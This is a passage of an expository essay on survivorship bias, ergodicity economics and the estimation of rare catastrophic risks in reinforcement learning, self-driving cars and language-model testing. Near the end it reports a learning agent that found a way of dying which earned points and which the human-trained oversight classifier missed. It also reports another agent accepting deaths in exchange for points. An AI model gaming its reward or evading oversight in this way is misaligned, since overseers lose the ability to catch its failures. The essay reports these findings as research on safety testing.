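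| 50% | +2.5% | 0 | $100 |
| 100% | +5% | −5.1% | $0.52 |

### A robot and a gambler

In Baumann and colleagues' delivery robot example, the crowd route earns about 89 points a trip and the safe route earns 80. But a robot that always takes the crowd route completes only 99 trips on average before the fatal one, so it earns about 8,900 points on average over its lifetime. A robot on the safe route passes that total on its 112th trip and keeps earning.

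The expected value gives the right answer here if the designer counts enough trips. From the 23rd trip onwards, the mean total is lower for robots on the crowd route than for those on the safe route. An ordinary learner that plans far ahead would therefore choose the safe route if its record included the fatal trips, so adding those missing records would help the robot more than changing its objective.

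Planning further ahead does not help the gambler, because the expected gain from staking everything keeps growing. In *Reinforcement learning with non-ergodic reward increments*, Baumann, Noorani and colleagues (2023) tested proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, on the coin toss, with PPO choosing the stake in each round. After 100,000 training episodes, it played 100 games of 1,000 rounds, starting each with 100 points. The median result was 0.00025 points, while the mean was 115 because a few games ended with large gains.

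The researchers then trained PPO again, this time rewarding it for changes in the logarithm of wealth. The median rose to 5,645 points and the mean to 15,883. Always staking 25%, the best policy, would give a median of about 50,000, far more than the new policy achieved. In some training runs, the agent learned to stake nothing. When the researchers ran the original policy a million times, its mean was about 48,000, higher than the new policy's, so PPO had done fairly well at its original task of maximising the mean.

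PPO's training data included its losses. It learned a ruinous policy because it maximised an average that few players ever experience.

### Three remedies

Some reinforcement learning methods already maximise the average reward per step over unlimited time. Baumann and colleagues point out that these methods still take an expected value first, so they would stake everything on the coin toss. Their 2026 overview describes three other approaches, and each learned to do better than the standard method.

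One approach is to learn a transformation of the agent's total reward from data. The algorithm measures how the size of the rewards varies with the total so far, then looks for a function of the total whose changes have roughly constant variance. In the coin toss, that function is the logarithm, because the swings are proportional to wealth. The agent then trains on changes in the transformed total. The method also improved performance on two standard tests, balancing a pole on a cart and moving a simulated arm to a target.

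*Beyond expected value* (2025) instead adds an estimate of the long-run growth rate to the objective, so the agent maximises a weighted mix of this estimate and its expected reward. The estimate comes from the geometric mean of rewards in a sliding window along a single run. With all the weight on growth, the agent learned a winning strategy for the coin toss.

The remaining approach changes the training but not the reward. The agent faces the same choice many times in one episode, and its gains and losses compound. Suppose it can keep its wealth or take a gamble that multiplies it by 1.5 or 0.6. An agent that maximises the mean of a single round will gamble if the chance of the bad result is below 56%, while one that maximises growth will gamble only if it is below 44%. Training on repeated choices moves the agent towards the lower threshold.

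Researchers have tried these methods only in fairly simple environments. The learned transformation needs a whole sequence of returns, and it does not account for the possibility that the right transformation varies with the agent's situation and actions. The geometric-mean method works only with a limited set of discrete actions, and users have to tune the weight on growth and the length of the window. Repeated training requires the agent to learn how its situation changes over time, which is hard in complex environments. Baumann and colleagues add that nobody has a good measure of how far a task departs from ergodicity.

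All three methods also learn from rewards the agent has received. A single factor of zero in the window would make the geometric mean zero, but an agent that is still playing has never had one.

### The right average with the wrong probabilities

Ergodicity economics corrects the choice of which average to maximise, but survivorship bias distorts the probabilities used to calculate whichever average is chosen. Peters and Adamou (2026), in *The time interpretation of expected utility theory*, assume that the decision-maker knows every possible outcome and its probability, but a survivor often lacks this knowledge.

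Suppose the coin toss also has a 1% chance in each round that the player loses the whole stake, with heads and tails sharing the other 99% equally. The growth rate becomes:

0.495 ln(1 + 0.5f) + 0.495 ln(1 − 0.4f) + 0.01 ln(1 − f)

The best stake is now about 19%. Suppose a newcomer has to learn the odds from surviving players who staked everything each round. Any player who hit the 1% event lost everything and left the game, so the survivors' records contain equal numbers of heads and tails and no total losses. From these records, a newcomer who maximises growth will calculate a stake of 25%. A newcomer who maximises the mean will stake everything, as they would with the full record.

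The table gives the best stakes according to a full record, and what happens to a newcomer who stakes 25%.

| Chance of losing the whole stake | Stake that maximises the mean | Stake that maximises growth | Growth per round at 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 25% | +0.62% |
| 1% | 100% | 19% | +0.33% |
| 3% | 100% | 8% | −0.26% |
| 5% | 0 | 0 | −0.84% |

A player who relies on the survivors' record stakes 25% in every row. When the risk of catastrophe is 1%, growth is only slightly below the 0.37% a round that the best stake would give. At 3%, staking 25% turns a slightly profitable game into a losing one. At 5%, a player with either objective who saw the full record would not play at all.

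The missing event would be in the data if the earlier players had staked less. Anyone who staked 25% of their wealth would have survived with the other 75% and could have recorded the event.

Maximising growth protects against ruin only if the recorded probability of ruin is above zero. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so a player who uses this rule will never stake everything if there is any recorded chance of losing it all, even one in a trillion. But if the recorded chance is zero, that outcome drops out of the expected logarithm, as it would from any average.

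A robot cannot risk only part of itself in the crowd, so it has no equivalent of a smaller stake. If destruction counts as a total loss, a robot that maximises logarithmic growth would permanently avoid the crowd once it saw one fatal trip in the record, however large the reward. If the record came only from survivors, it would contain no fatal trips, and the robot would ignore the danger.

Many agents have to stop well before their wealth reaches zero. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Boundary-Induced Apparent Risk Aversion in Nonergodic Multiplicative Growth*, study a player who must stop when wealth falls to a threshold and then leaves with less than the threshold amount. They prove that the best fixed stake is always below the Kelly stake if wealth changes continuously and could reach the threshold in the time available.

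In their main example, the player wins the amount staked with probability 55% and otherwise loses it, which makes the Kelly stake 10%. According to their formula for long games, a player who starts with twice the threshold should stake only about 6%. The smaller stake cuts the chance of ever falling to the threshold from about 50% to 20%. An observer who did not know about the threshold might think the player unusually averse to risk.

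When losses come in jumps, a threshold can instead make it best to stake more than the Kelly criterion recommends. Suppose a player with 105 must stop playing on falling to 100 or below, but may then keep 90. Losing a stake of 22% would otherwise leave the player with 82, so being stopped is a gain. Zhang and colleagues also assume known odds, so a survivor using their formula would still need a reliable estimate of the chance of loss.

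### One robot's fate and the fleet's record

Distrusting the ensemble average is consistent with using the ensemble to estimate the hazard, because average wealth and the frequency of an event are different quantities. In the coin toss, a few very rich players dominate average wealth, so it is a poor guide to what will happen to one player. A count of events gives each round the same weight whether the player is rich or poor, and the resulting frequency estimates the probability that a player faces in the next round.

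The long-run growth rate depends on this probability. A player in the coin toss can estimate the chance of tails from experience because tails does not end the game, but a robot cannot learn its hazard this way because the failure would end its run.

The robot's owner can estimate the hazard from the fleet's full record and then use it to work out the prospects of a single robot, which has no chance of using the crowd route forever. The fleet's average earnings would not show this, but its record is the best source for the hazard, provided that the robots face the same danger and the record includes their last trips.

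### Objections from economists

Doctor, Wakker and Wang (2020), in *Economists’ views on the ergodicity problem*, reject the claim that mainstream economics made a mistake about averages. In expected utility theory, each amount of money has a utility, and a person chooses the option with the highest sum of utilities weighted by their probabilities. The theory applies to a choice made only once and does not require anyone to experience the average, so it needs no assumption about ergodicity.

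Peters and Gell-Mann think the one-off gamble is ill-conceived because losing a bet changes which bets a person can make next. They acknowledge one exception, a coin toss after which the player dies whatever the result, and say they did not develop their methods for it.

The economist Roger Farmer makes the simpler point in *The Peters Paradox* that economists have long used logarithmic utility functions, and that a person with such a function would refuse the coin toss. Peters and Adamou themselves prove that maximising expected utility also maximises long-run growth if the utility function fits the way wealth changes. The right function is linear when gains and losses are fixed amounts, logarithmic when they are proportional to wealth, and a square root in one case between the two.

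Peters and Adamou think this explains where utility functions come from. Their theory also makes the testable prediction that people will appear to change their attitude to risk when their wealth starts to change in a different way.

Doctor and colleagues also argue that the average growth rate can be a bad guide to choice. In their example, a person has $10,000 and faces three rounds. Process A divides wealth by 1,000 every round, leaving less than a cent. Process B multiplies wealth by 10 with probability 99.99%, and otherwise reduces it to almost nothing. B gives a better than 99.9% chance of finishing with $10 million. Yet A has the higher average growth rate, because B's rare loss is so extreme.

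Over tens of thousands of rounds, B would end up below A, and a supporter could reply that growth rates are meant for such long games. By then, however, both processes would have left the person with practically nothing. The objection is strong for short games. The example also shows how much the criterion depends on rare losses. Most records of a few hundred rounds would not include the loss, and anyone relying on them would prefer B.

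An exchange in *Econ Journal Watch* covered similar questions. Matthew Ford and John Kay, in *The Limitations of Growth-Optimal Approaches to Decision Making Under Uncertainty* (2023), describe ergodicity economics as the older theory of maximising growth with a new philosophical justification. They argue that no general theory of decisions under uncertainty can leave out psychology. Oliver Hulme and ten co-authors, including Peters, answered in a *Reply* (2023) that Ford and Kay had wrongly assumed the theory applies only where no measurable uncertainty remains. In their *Rejoinder on Ergodicity Economics*, Ford and Kay maintain that their criticism is still unanswered.

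In the coin toss, even with the best stake of 25%, about 31% of players have less than they started with after 100 rounds, and about 4% do after 1,000. Two people could agree on the growth rate and still disagree about whether a 31% chance of losing money is acceptable. Ford and Kay therefore seem right that, over periods of that length, the growth rate alone is not enough to make the choice.

### An experiment on human choices

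*Ergodicity-breaking reveals time optimal decision making in humans* (Meder, Rabe and colleagues, 2019) tested the prediction that people adapt to the way their wealth changes. Eighteen participants began each of two days with 1,000 Danish kroner, about $155. They learned how images affected their wealth, then made 312 choices between gambles involving those images. On one day the images added or subtracted fixed amounts, and on the other they multiplied wealth. At the end of each day, the experimenters applied ten randomly chosen results to each participant's money.

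The researchers measured risk aversion on a scale where 0 is linear utility and 1 is logarithmic utility. The theory predicts a rise of 1 from the additive day to the multiplicative day. The average rise was 1.00, and risk aversion increased in all 18 participants.

The evidence was weaker in the 25 choices each day for which linear and logarithmic utility gave different predictions. On the multiplicative day, participants chose the logarithmic option 72% of the time, as predicted. On the additive day, they were predicted to favour the linear option, but they split almost evenly.

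Doctor and colleagues, who examined a preliminary version of the study, argue that it treated each choice as a separate gamble although participants received only the final payout. They also suggest that multiplicative gambles are harder to assess, and that people avoid gambles whose odds they cannot work out. Meder and colleagues found no sign that participants had learned the images better on the additive day, but they do not claim that the result holds beyond these participants and this task.

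The experiment also kept participants from seeing ruin. While they were learning the images, their wealth had to stay between zero and 5,000 kroner, so the researchers discarded any sequence of images that would have taken it outside that range. On the additive day, this mostly removed sequences with heavy losses. Every image still appeared 37 times, so each loss was as frequent as it should have been. But participants never saw a run of losses end in bankruptcy, and they could not finish the experiment in debt. Their choices are therefore evidence of how people respond to compounding gains and losses, but we can learn little from them about how people respond to a risk of ruin.

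## How much a record without a catastrophe can show

An agent needs to estimate its chance of ruin, whichever average it maximises. A robot that has completed 100 trips has no fatal trips to count, but its safe trips still limit how high the risk per trip could plausibly be, provided that someone chose to track the robot before its first trip and would have noticed its loss.

### The rule of three

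If the hazard is p, a robot completes n trips with probability (1 − p)^n. At a hazard of 5%, only 0.6% of robots would complete 100 trips, so a robot that has done so probably faces a lower hazard. The usual convention is to rule out any hazard that would give such a record a probability below 5%. The highest hazard that remains is the solution of (1 − p)^n = 0.05:

95% upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

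For 100 trips, this bound is 2.95%. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small, so the bound is roughly 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, gives the number of trials without a failure needed for three common targets: 29 for a failure rate below 10%, 299 for 1% and 2,995 for 0.1%.

The 95% refers to all the robots that set out, not to the survivors. Suppose 1,000 robots face a 5% hazard on each trip. About six complete 100 trips, and all six calculate that their hazard is below 3%. The method is wrong for every survivor but still easily meets the 95% standard, because only those six of the 1,000 robots reach the wrong conclusion.

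The bound also assumes that the trials are independent and resemble normal operation. If the robot made its 100 trips on ten days, and the danger depended entirely on the day, it has had only ten independent trials and the bound is 26%. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) develops methods for software tests that may be related in this way.

A clean record is weaker evidence about rarer dangers. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) compares a given failure rate with a rate half as high. After 520 trials without a failure, the odds of a 1% rate against a 0.5% rate fall by a factor of about 14, but the odds of a 0.1% rate against a 0.05% rate fall by a factor of only 1.3. Halving the odds takes about 1.4/p clean trials, where p is the higher rate, so a tester limited to 100,000 trials cannot halve them if p is below about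 1 in 72,000. Kaur examined eight sets of AI safety tests and found them large enough for common harms but several orders of magnitude too small for rare, catastrophic ones.

Some methods try to estimate the chance of a new kind of mishap from the number of kinds that have occurred exactly once. If five kinds have each occurred once in 1,000 trips, the chance that the next trip brings a new kind is roughly 5 in 1,000. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) uses the same count to calculate an upper bound on this chance, and tests the bound in 1,000 simulated evaluations of 3,000 sessions each. A survivor could use this method for mishaps like a lost parcel, but the count leaves out fatal mishaps, which matter most, because they can never appear in a survivor's log.

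### How much depends on the prior

The earlier estimate of 1/102 after 100 safe trips came from a uniform prior, in which every hazard is equally likely. The Jeffreys prior, another standard choice for someone with no information, gives more weight to hazards near 0% and 100%. It gives an estimate of 1/202, about half as large. The table adds two other priors.

| Prior | Estimated hazard at the start | After 100 safe trips | After 1,000 safe trips |
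|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 50% | 0.98% | 0.10% |
| Jeffreys | 50% | 0.50% | 0.05% |
| Either 1% or 0.01%, with even odds | 0.505% | 0.28% | 0.01% |
| Even odds that there is no danger at all, otherwise uniform | 25% | 0.01% | 0.0001% |

The highest estimate is about 100 times the lowest after 100 trips, and about 1,000 times the lowest after 1,000 trips. The relative disagreement grows because the estimates all fall towards zero, but at different speeds. With a coin, more flips would bring such estimates together.

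The last row matters because of an old objection to the uniform prior. Laplace used that prior to calculate the chance that the sun would not rise the next day. He believed it had risen for 5,000 years, or 1,826,213 days, which gives a chance of 1 in 1,826,215. But as Hutter (2007) explains in *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation*, a uniform prior gives zero probability to any exact value, including a hazard of zero, so no number of sunrises could persuade Laplace that the sun will always rise. Someone who starts by giving that possibility even odds becomes 99% sure of it after 100 sunrises.

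*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) argues that an analyst with relevant knowledge should put it into the prior, because standard "uninformative" priors give conflicting results. It also warns that using an upper bound to be cautious can lead to the riskier choice. Suppose the robots can use an old route with a known hazard of 2% or a new one with 100 safe trips on record. An owner who compares 2% with the new route's upper bound of 2.95% will keep using the old route, although all four priors in the table give an estimate below 1% for the new route's hazard.

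### Miles without a death

In *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) applied the zero-failure formula to self-driving cars. American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. A self-driving fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate was no higher. A fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at 25 miles per hour, would take about 12.5 years to drive that far.

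Google's test cars had driven about 1.3 million miles by 2015 without killing anyone. By the rule of three, this record could rule out only death rates above about 230 per 100 million miles, about 200 times the human rate. Robotaxi fleets have since driven far more. It takes much less driving to compare rates of less severe outcomes. Human driving leads to 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, so about 3.9 million miles without a reported injury would be enough to show a lower rate.

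The 275 million miles is a minimum. One death during the test would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles. To estimate the death rate to within 20%, rather than just show that it is low enough, the testers would need to observe about 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles at human drivers' death rate. Kalra and Paddock conclude that test driving alone cannot show that the cars are safe enough before they go on sale.

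The calculation also assumes that the cars do not change. Developers often update the software, and strictly speaking each new version starts from zero miles.

### Conservative Bayesian inference

Prior knowledge could reduce the number of miles needed, but engineers can rarely justify a complete prior. For example, checking a simple emergency braking system might give them good reason to be 90% confident that a car meets some safety target, but they may still have no idea how to spread the remaining 10% over higher death rates. Any choice would add an assumption, and with few or no failures on record, it could determine the answer.

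Researchers developed conservative Bayesian inference to avoid this, originally for software in settings such as nuclear plants. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) extended it to cars in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*. Their version needs a target rate ε, the engineers' confidence θ before road testing that the car meets the target, and a lower bound on the rate. It then finds the prior that fits these inputs and gives the least confidence in the claim the engineers want to make.

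Suppose the claim is that the death rate per mile is no higher than p, where p is above the target. Zhao and colleagues prove that the worst prior puts all its weight on two rates. If there have been no deaths, one is the target itself, because a car that only just meets the target is the least likely of the good cars to have a clean record. The other is just above p, because that is where a bad car is most likely to have one. After n miles, this gives:

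minimum confidence = θ(1 − ε)^n / [θ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − p)^n]

In an example from Zhao and colleagues, engineers aim for a car 100 times safer than human drivers and want to be 95% confident that it is at least as safe as a human driver. If they start out 90% confident that they have met the 100-fold target, they need 69 million miles without a death. If they start out only 10% confident, they need 476 million, well above the 275 million in Kalra and Paddock's calculation.

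After 100 trips, the company's robots put the probability that they were in safe districts at 73%. The formula gives the same figure for an owner who knows only that the hazard has a 50% chance of being at most 0.01%, and who wants to show that it is at most 1%. The robots' prior, with its two possible hazards, was therefore the most cautious one consistent with that belief.

Anyone whose beliefs fit the partial statement should be at least as confident as the formula indicates, but the formula can overstate confidence if the statement is wrong. Suppose the engineers claim 90% confidence at the start when their evidence justifies only 10%. After 69 million miles they will report 95% confidence, but the right figure is 19%. The survivors of a dangerous programme would have no deaths on record to reveal the mistake, so θ has to be based on evidence other than their own survival.

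Testing also cannot support any claim stronger than the target, however many miles the cars drive, because the engineers haven't specified how far below the target the rate might be. Once deaths occur, the method requires far more miles than a uniform prior would. With 43 deaths on record, showing a rate 20% below the human one would take about 79 billion miles instead of 6.4 billion. This is because the worst prior then puts the 90% probability at the floor, one death in 10^15 miles, where 43 deaths would be almost impossible, so the record counts heavily against the engineers' initial belief.

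### Extrapolating from milder events

Mild accidents are much more common than deaths and so provide more data, but a lower rate of minor events does not necessarily mean a lower risk of death. Waymo reported that its test cars handed control to a human driver 528 times over 51 months. Zhao and colleagues used these data to forecast further handovers, but they warn that treating the handover rate as a measure of safety is wrong and potentially dangerous. A better system might hand over control less often, but its human drivers might also become less alert.

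Extrapolation is easier to justify if mild and fatal events differ only in size, as weak and strong collisions might. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics concerned with rare large values, provides a standard method. The analyst chooses a high threshold u and fits a curve called the generalised Pareto distribution to the amounts by which losses exceed it:

P(loss exceeds u + y, given that it exceeds u) = (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ)

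Here σ sets the scale and ξ determines how slowly the tail falls. As ξ approaches zero, the curve approaches the exponential e^(−y/σ). For many distributions, the excesses over a sufficiently high threshold follow this curve closely. The analyst extends the curve to the size of a fatal loss, then multiplies its value there by the frequency of losses above u.

Suppose any collision stronger than 20 units destroys a robot. On 10% of trips the robot has a collision stronger than 10 units, and the excess over 10 is exponentially distributed with a mean of 4.34 units. The hazard per trip is then 10% × e^(−10/4.34), or 1%.

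The survivors' logs contain no collisions above 20, which lowers the average excess to 3.23. An analyst who fits an exponential curve to these logs will estimate the hazard at 0.41%. An analyst who knows that the logs stop at 20 can recover the true 1% by fitting a curve that is cut off at that point.

The correction is harder if the danger increases gradually. Suppose collisions of 15 to 20 units also destroy half the robots they hit. The true hazard is now 2.1%, but the uncorrected fit gives about 0.7%, even if the analyst knows exactly how often each size of collision is fatal. Selection removes data closest to the fatal range, where they matter most for fitting the curve.

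Even a full record of mild collisions is useful only if the fatal ones lie on the same curve. If vandals destroy some of the robots, accidental bumps provide no information about that danger. The shape of the curve is also hard to estimate. If ξ is 0.2 instead of zero, with the same σ, a collision 30 units above the threshold is 13 times as likely. With only 30 collisions above the threshold, the standard error of the estimate of ξ is about 0.2.

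### Tests on language models

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tested whether extrapolation can predict failures too rare to appear in a small sample. A language model chooses its words partly at random, so it may refuse a dangerous request many times and then answer it. The researchers measured the probability that each query would produce a specified harmful output, so they could rank queries by risk even if none had yet produced that output.

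One forecasting method converts each query's probability, p, to a score, −log(−log p), and takes the ten highest scores in a small test set. Extreme value theory suggests that, near the top, the logarithm of the fraction of queries above a given score should fall roughly in a straight line as the score rises. The method fits that line to the ten scores and extends it to predict the highest probability among a much larger number of queries.

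The main experiment covered 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with 100,000 machine-written queries about each. From test sets of 100 to 1,000 queries, the method predicted how risky the riskiest of 10,000 to 90,000 other queries would be. Its predictions were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, compared with 2.4 orders of magnitude for a simpler method that fitted a log-normal distribution to all the queries. When the method forecast from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% of its predictions were within a factor of ten. It underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the simpler method.

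These are good results for such a long extrapolation, but the conditions were favourable. Jones and colleagues drew the test queries and the later queries from the same source. Queries that got harmful answers also stayed in the data, so the study tests extrapolation without survivorship bias.

A small test can miss failures that a larger one finds. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful requests to the model Llama-3.1-8B. When the model gave its single most predictable answer to each, 1.6% of the requests produced a harmful answer, but when it answered each request 10,000 times, 74% produced at least one. They also report that extreme value theory, applied to estimates for individual requests, can accurately predict the worst case among new requests. But *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman,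 Gillman and colleagues, 2026) describes this area of research as still in its infancy.

In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) found conditions under which the method from Jones and colleagues fails. They used it to forecast the highest probability, across toxic prompts from real users, that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models.

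One cause they identify is a rare kind of input missing from the test set. In one of their experiments, an agent had to cross a grid to reach a goal, and about 0.15% of the grids contained many traps. A test set of 96 grids would include none of these about 87% of the time, while the 1,920 grids used later would include about three. A line fitted to grids without traps cannot predict how the agent will behave among traps. Schwarzer and Niekum show that when there is no such hidden group, random error tends to make the forecast too high, which fits the low share of underestimates that Jones and colleagues found.

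One solution is to retrain the agent so that its worst results lie closer to the line. This reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of 14 on the grids and about 60 in a game where a language model had to keep a password secret. But the training requires large sets of examples that include the rare failures, so a survivor with no record of fatal failures could not use this method to forecast them.

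### Near misses

People also have trouble learning from the dangerous events that survivors do record. Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How near-misses influence decision making under risk*, asked students and NASA staff and contractors to rate a project manager whose mission had succeeded, failed, or escaped failure by luck. They rated the lucky manager about as highly as the successful one. In further experiments, people who knew about near misses made riskier choices than those who did not. The danger felt smaller to them, though they did not necessarily think it less probable.

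The effect of a near miss depends on how people interpret it. Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, found that people underestimate later danger when they see a near miss as a disaster that did not occur. Seeing it as a disaster that almost happened can make them more careful.

A robot's near miss should usually raise its estimate of the hazard. Suppose half of all dangerous encounters are fatal, and the robot starts with a uniform prior over the chance of an encounter on each trip. After 100 trips without an encounter, it should estimate a 0.49% chance of a fatal encounter on the next trip. If it had one encounter during those 100 trips and survived, the estimate should double to 0.98%.

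Surviving an encounter can be partly reassuring if the robot does not know how often encounters are fatal. With a uniform prior on the fatality rate too, surviving one encounter lowers the expected rate from a half to a third. The estimated hazard is then 0.65%, still higher than if the robot had never had an encounter.

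## When resets correct the bias

A robot that can be destroyed only once has to use safe trips and near misses to estimate its risk of destruction. Much of reinforcement learning avoids this limit by training in episodes. When the agent fails, the environment resets to a starting state and the agent tries again, while the learning program keeps the record of the failure.

Suppose the delivery company sets up a test district with a real crowd, runs the learning program on a server, and replaces each wrecked robot with an identical one. Out of 10,000 trips through the crowd, about 100 end in destruction, which gives the correct hazard of 1%. The estimate would typically be off by about 0.1 percentage points by chance, and more trips would reduce that error.

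The estimate is unbiased only if the log includes each fatal trip and marks it as fatal. Each reset also has to restore the conditions in which robots will start their real work, and the test district has to be as dangerous as the real ones. Finally, the robots have to keep using the crowd route, because nobody can count destructions on a route that no robot takes.

### Why the episode ended

Leaving fatal trips out of the log makes the estimated hazard zero, as it did at the depot. But a learner can also go wrong with every fatal trip on file if the log does not say why each episode ended. Many training episodes end only because they reach a time limit. Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017), in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, explain how a value-based learner should treat the two kinds of ending when the real task has no time limit:

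target = reward, if the environment ended the episode

target = reward + γ × value of next state, otherwise, including at a time limit

The table applies this rule to the delivery robots. As before, γ is 0.99 per trip, a completed trip earns 90 points on the crowd route or 80 on the safe route, and a fatal trip earns nothing.

| Events the learner treats as ending all future reward | Value of safe route | Value of crowd route |
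|---|---|---|
| Destruction only (correct) | 8,000 | 4,480 |
| Destruction and a limit of 100 trips | 4,020 | 3,480 |
| Destruction and a limit of 10 trips | 730 | 780 |
| Neither | 8,000 | 8,910 |

With a limit of 100 trips, one safe trip in 100 ends an episode, so a learner that counts time limits as destruction estimates a 1% hazard on a route that has none. With a limit of 10 trips, the false hazard is 10%. This hides most of the difference in danger between the routes and makes the crowd route look better.

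In the last row, the software makes the opposite mistake and marks a destruction as a routine ending. The learner then counts the replacement robot's points as if the wrecked robot had carried on, so it treats a crash as losing only one trip's points. The resulting value of 8,910 is close to the 9,000 that a learner would calculate from survivors alone.

Pardo and colleagues found that treating time limits correctly greatly improved learning. A simulated one-legged robot trained in 200-step episodes learned to hop for at least a million steps. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the distinction as standard practice, but it still depends on the software correctly recording why each episode ended.

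If the task really ends at the time limit, the agent should account for the limit, which can make it reckless near the end. A delivery robot that maximises its average total over exactly 100 trips should take the safe route 89 times and the crowd route for the last 11, when it has few trips left to lose. In a similar test by Pardo and colleagues, a hopping robot given the remaining time learned to throw itself forward just before the limit and fall. Such a policy would be bad for a robot that had to keep working afterwards.

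### What the reset restores

A replacement robot may be safer than the one it replaces. Suppose that worn brakes raise the hazard per trip from 0.5% on a robot's first 50 trips to 1.5% on later ones. If the company starts every test with a new robot and stops after 50 trips, it will measure a hazard of 0.5%. It will then expect to lose 39% of its robots over 100 trips, but it will actually lose 63%.

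The company could correct this by starting some tests with worn robots. Pardo and colleagues likewise recommend varying the starting state when episodes are too short for the agent to reach every situation from one starting point.

The estimate also depends on who the pedestrians are. If employees play them, the test will include accidental collisions but no vandals, so the estimate will be right only for the test district.

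### When someone intervenes first

Safety measures can also remove crashes from the record. Suppose remote operators watch the 10,000 test trips and prevent half of the 100 destructions that would otherwise occur. The log then records 50 destructions, so the estimated hazard is 0.5% per trip. That figure is right for robots that always have equally good operators. If the company sends the robots out without operators, it will lose twice as many as it expects.

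An intervention censors the trip, because the log records what happened until the operator took over but not what would have happened next. Standard methods for censored data usually assume that the end of observation is unrelated to the danger. But operators step in because a trip looks dangerous, so the analyst cannot treat the trips they stop as ordinary safe trips that ended early.

Logging the interventions restores part of the missing information. If the operators stopped 200 trips, the hazard without intervention must be between 0.5%, if every stop was unnecessary, and 2.5%, if every stop prevented a destruction. To recover the true 1%, the company has to find out that a quarter of the stops were necessary. If the robots were cheap and nobody was at risk, it could tell operators to ignore a random sample of apparent emergencies. Otherwise it would need to log the robot's position,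 speed, sensor readings and software version at each stop, so that engineers could work out what the robot would have done.

*Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall, Daniel and colleagues, 2020) describes an analysis of this kind covering more than 6.1 million miles of automated driving around Phoenix, Arizona. A trained operator sat behind the wheel for almost all of those miles. Whenever an operator took over, Waymo simulated what the car would have done next, using the software the car was running at the time. If the simulated car crossed another road user's path, another model estimated how that person would have braked or swerved.

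The cars had 18 actual contacts with other road users, and the simulations added 29 that operators had probably prevented. Five of the eight most severe events were simulated. Counting only actual contacts would have missed more than half of the total and most of the worst cases.

Counting every takeover as a crash would have been much less accurate, because more than 99.9% of takeovers led to no contact in simulation. The simulated total is also uncertain, because Waymo modeled only one human reaction to each situation, although real people's reactions vary. Schwall and colleagues call such simulations informative but not definitive.

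An intervention can also teach the learner what it would have learned from the crash. In *Trial without Error* (2017), Saunders, Sastry and colleagues had a person watch a program learning to play Atari games. Whenever the program chose an action that the person considered catastrophic, the person replaced it with a safe one, and the program received a penalty. After about four and a half hours, a classifier trained on the person's decisions took over.

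The method prevented every catastrophe in Pong and Space Invaders, where the researchers had chosen catastrophes that were easy to recognise. In Road Runner, it cut deaths from 0.005 to 0.0001 per frame. After 16 million frames with an earlier version of the classifier, the program found a way of dying that earned extra points and that the classifier did not recognise, and deaths rose almost to the level of a program with no oversight.

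Saunders and colleagues also counted the blocked attempts, which showed how many catastrophes the program would have caused on its own. In Pong, the attempts became rare but never stopped, even after the program had mastered the game.

### Forgetting the crashes

A learner that has stopped crashing adds no new crashes to its data. Many learners train on a replay buffer, a store of recent experience in which new entries replace the oldest. If the delivery robots' buffer holds 10,000 trips, all by the crowd route, it contains about 100 destructions. The learner then switches to the safe route and tries the crowd on only 1% of trips. After another 10,000 trips, the buffer holds about 100 trips through the crowd, and there is a 37% chance that none of them destroyed a robot. The crowd route may then look better again, and the robots will return to it until enough of them are destroyed to make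 the learner switch back.

In *Combating Deep Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Reinforcement Learning*, Lipton, Kumar and colleagues (2016) named this cycle after Sisyphus, who had to push a boulder uphill forever. They studied deep Q-networks (DQNs), which use a neural network to estimate the value of each action. Training a network on new data can change its estimates for situations it no longer sees, whereas a table of counts would keep its old entries. Keeping all past experience does not fully solve this, because crashes become an ever smaller share of the examples.

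The researchers designed a simple game, Adventure Seeker, to show the effect. The player stands on a hill at a position between 0 and 1 and moves left or right by about 0.01 each turn. Positions farther right are higher and earn more points, but going past either edge is fatal. To play well, the player only needs to turn back before the top. The DQN quickly learned to do this, but with further training it repeatedly collapsed into a policy of always moving right. Its rate of fatal falls settled at a constant level.

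The remedy, intrinsic fear, adds a second network that learns to recognise dangerous states. After each catastrophe, the program adds the last few states before it to a permanent list of dangerous states and the earlier ones to a list of safe states. The second network trains on equal numbers from each list and estimates the probability, d, that a state is dangerous. The program then subtracts λ × d from the DQN's usual target, where λ sets the size of the penalty. In Adventure Seeker, the program listed the last five steps before each fall as dangerous, and λ was 40. Every program with intrinsic fear stopped dying within 14 runs.

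The results on Atari games were more mixed. Intrinsic fear raised the score in all three games the researchers tried, but in Seaquest the program died about as often as an ordinary DQN. Lipton and colleagues suggest that it may have found a strategy that accepted deaths in exchange for points. The method assumes that a good policy never needs to go near a catastrophe, and that the program can recognise a catastrophe once it has happened.

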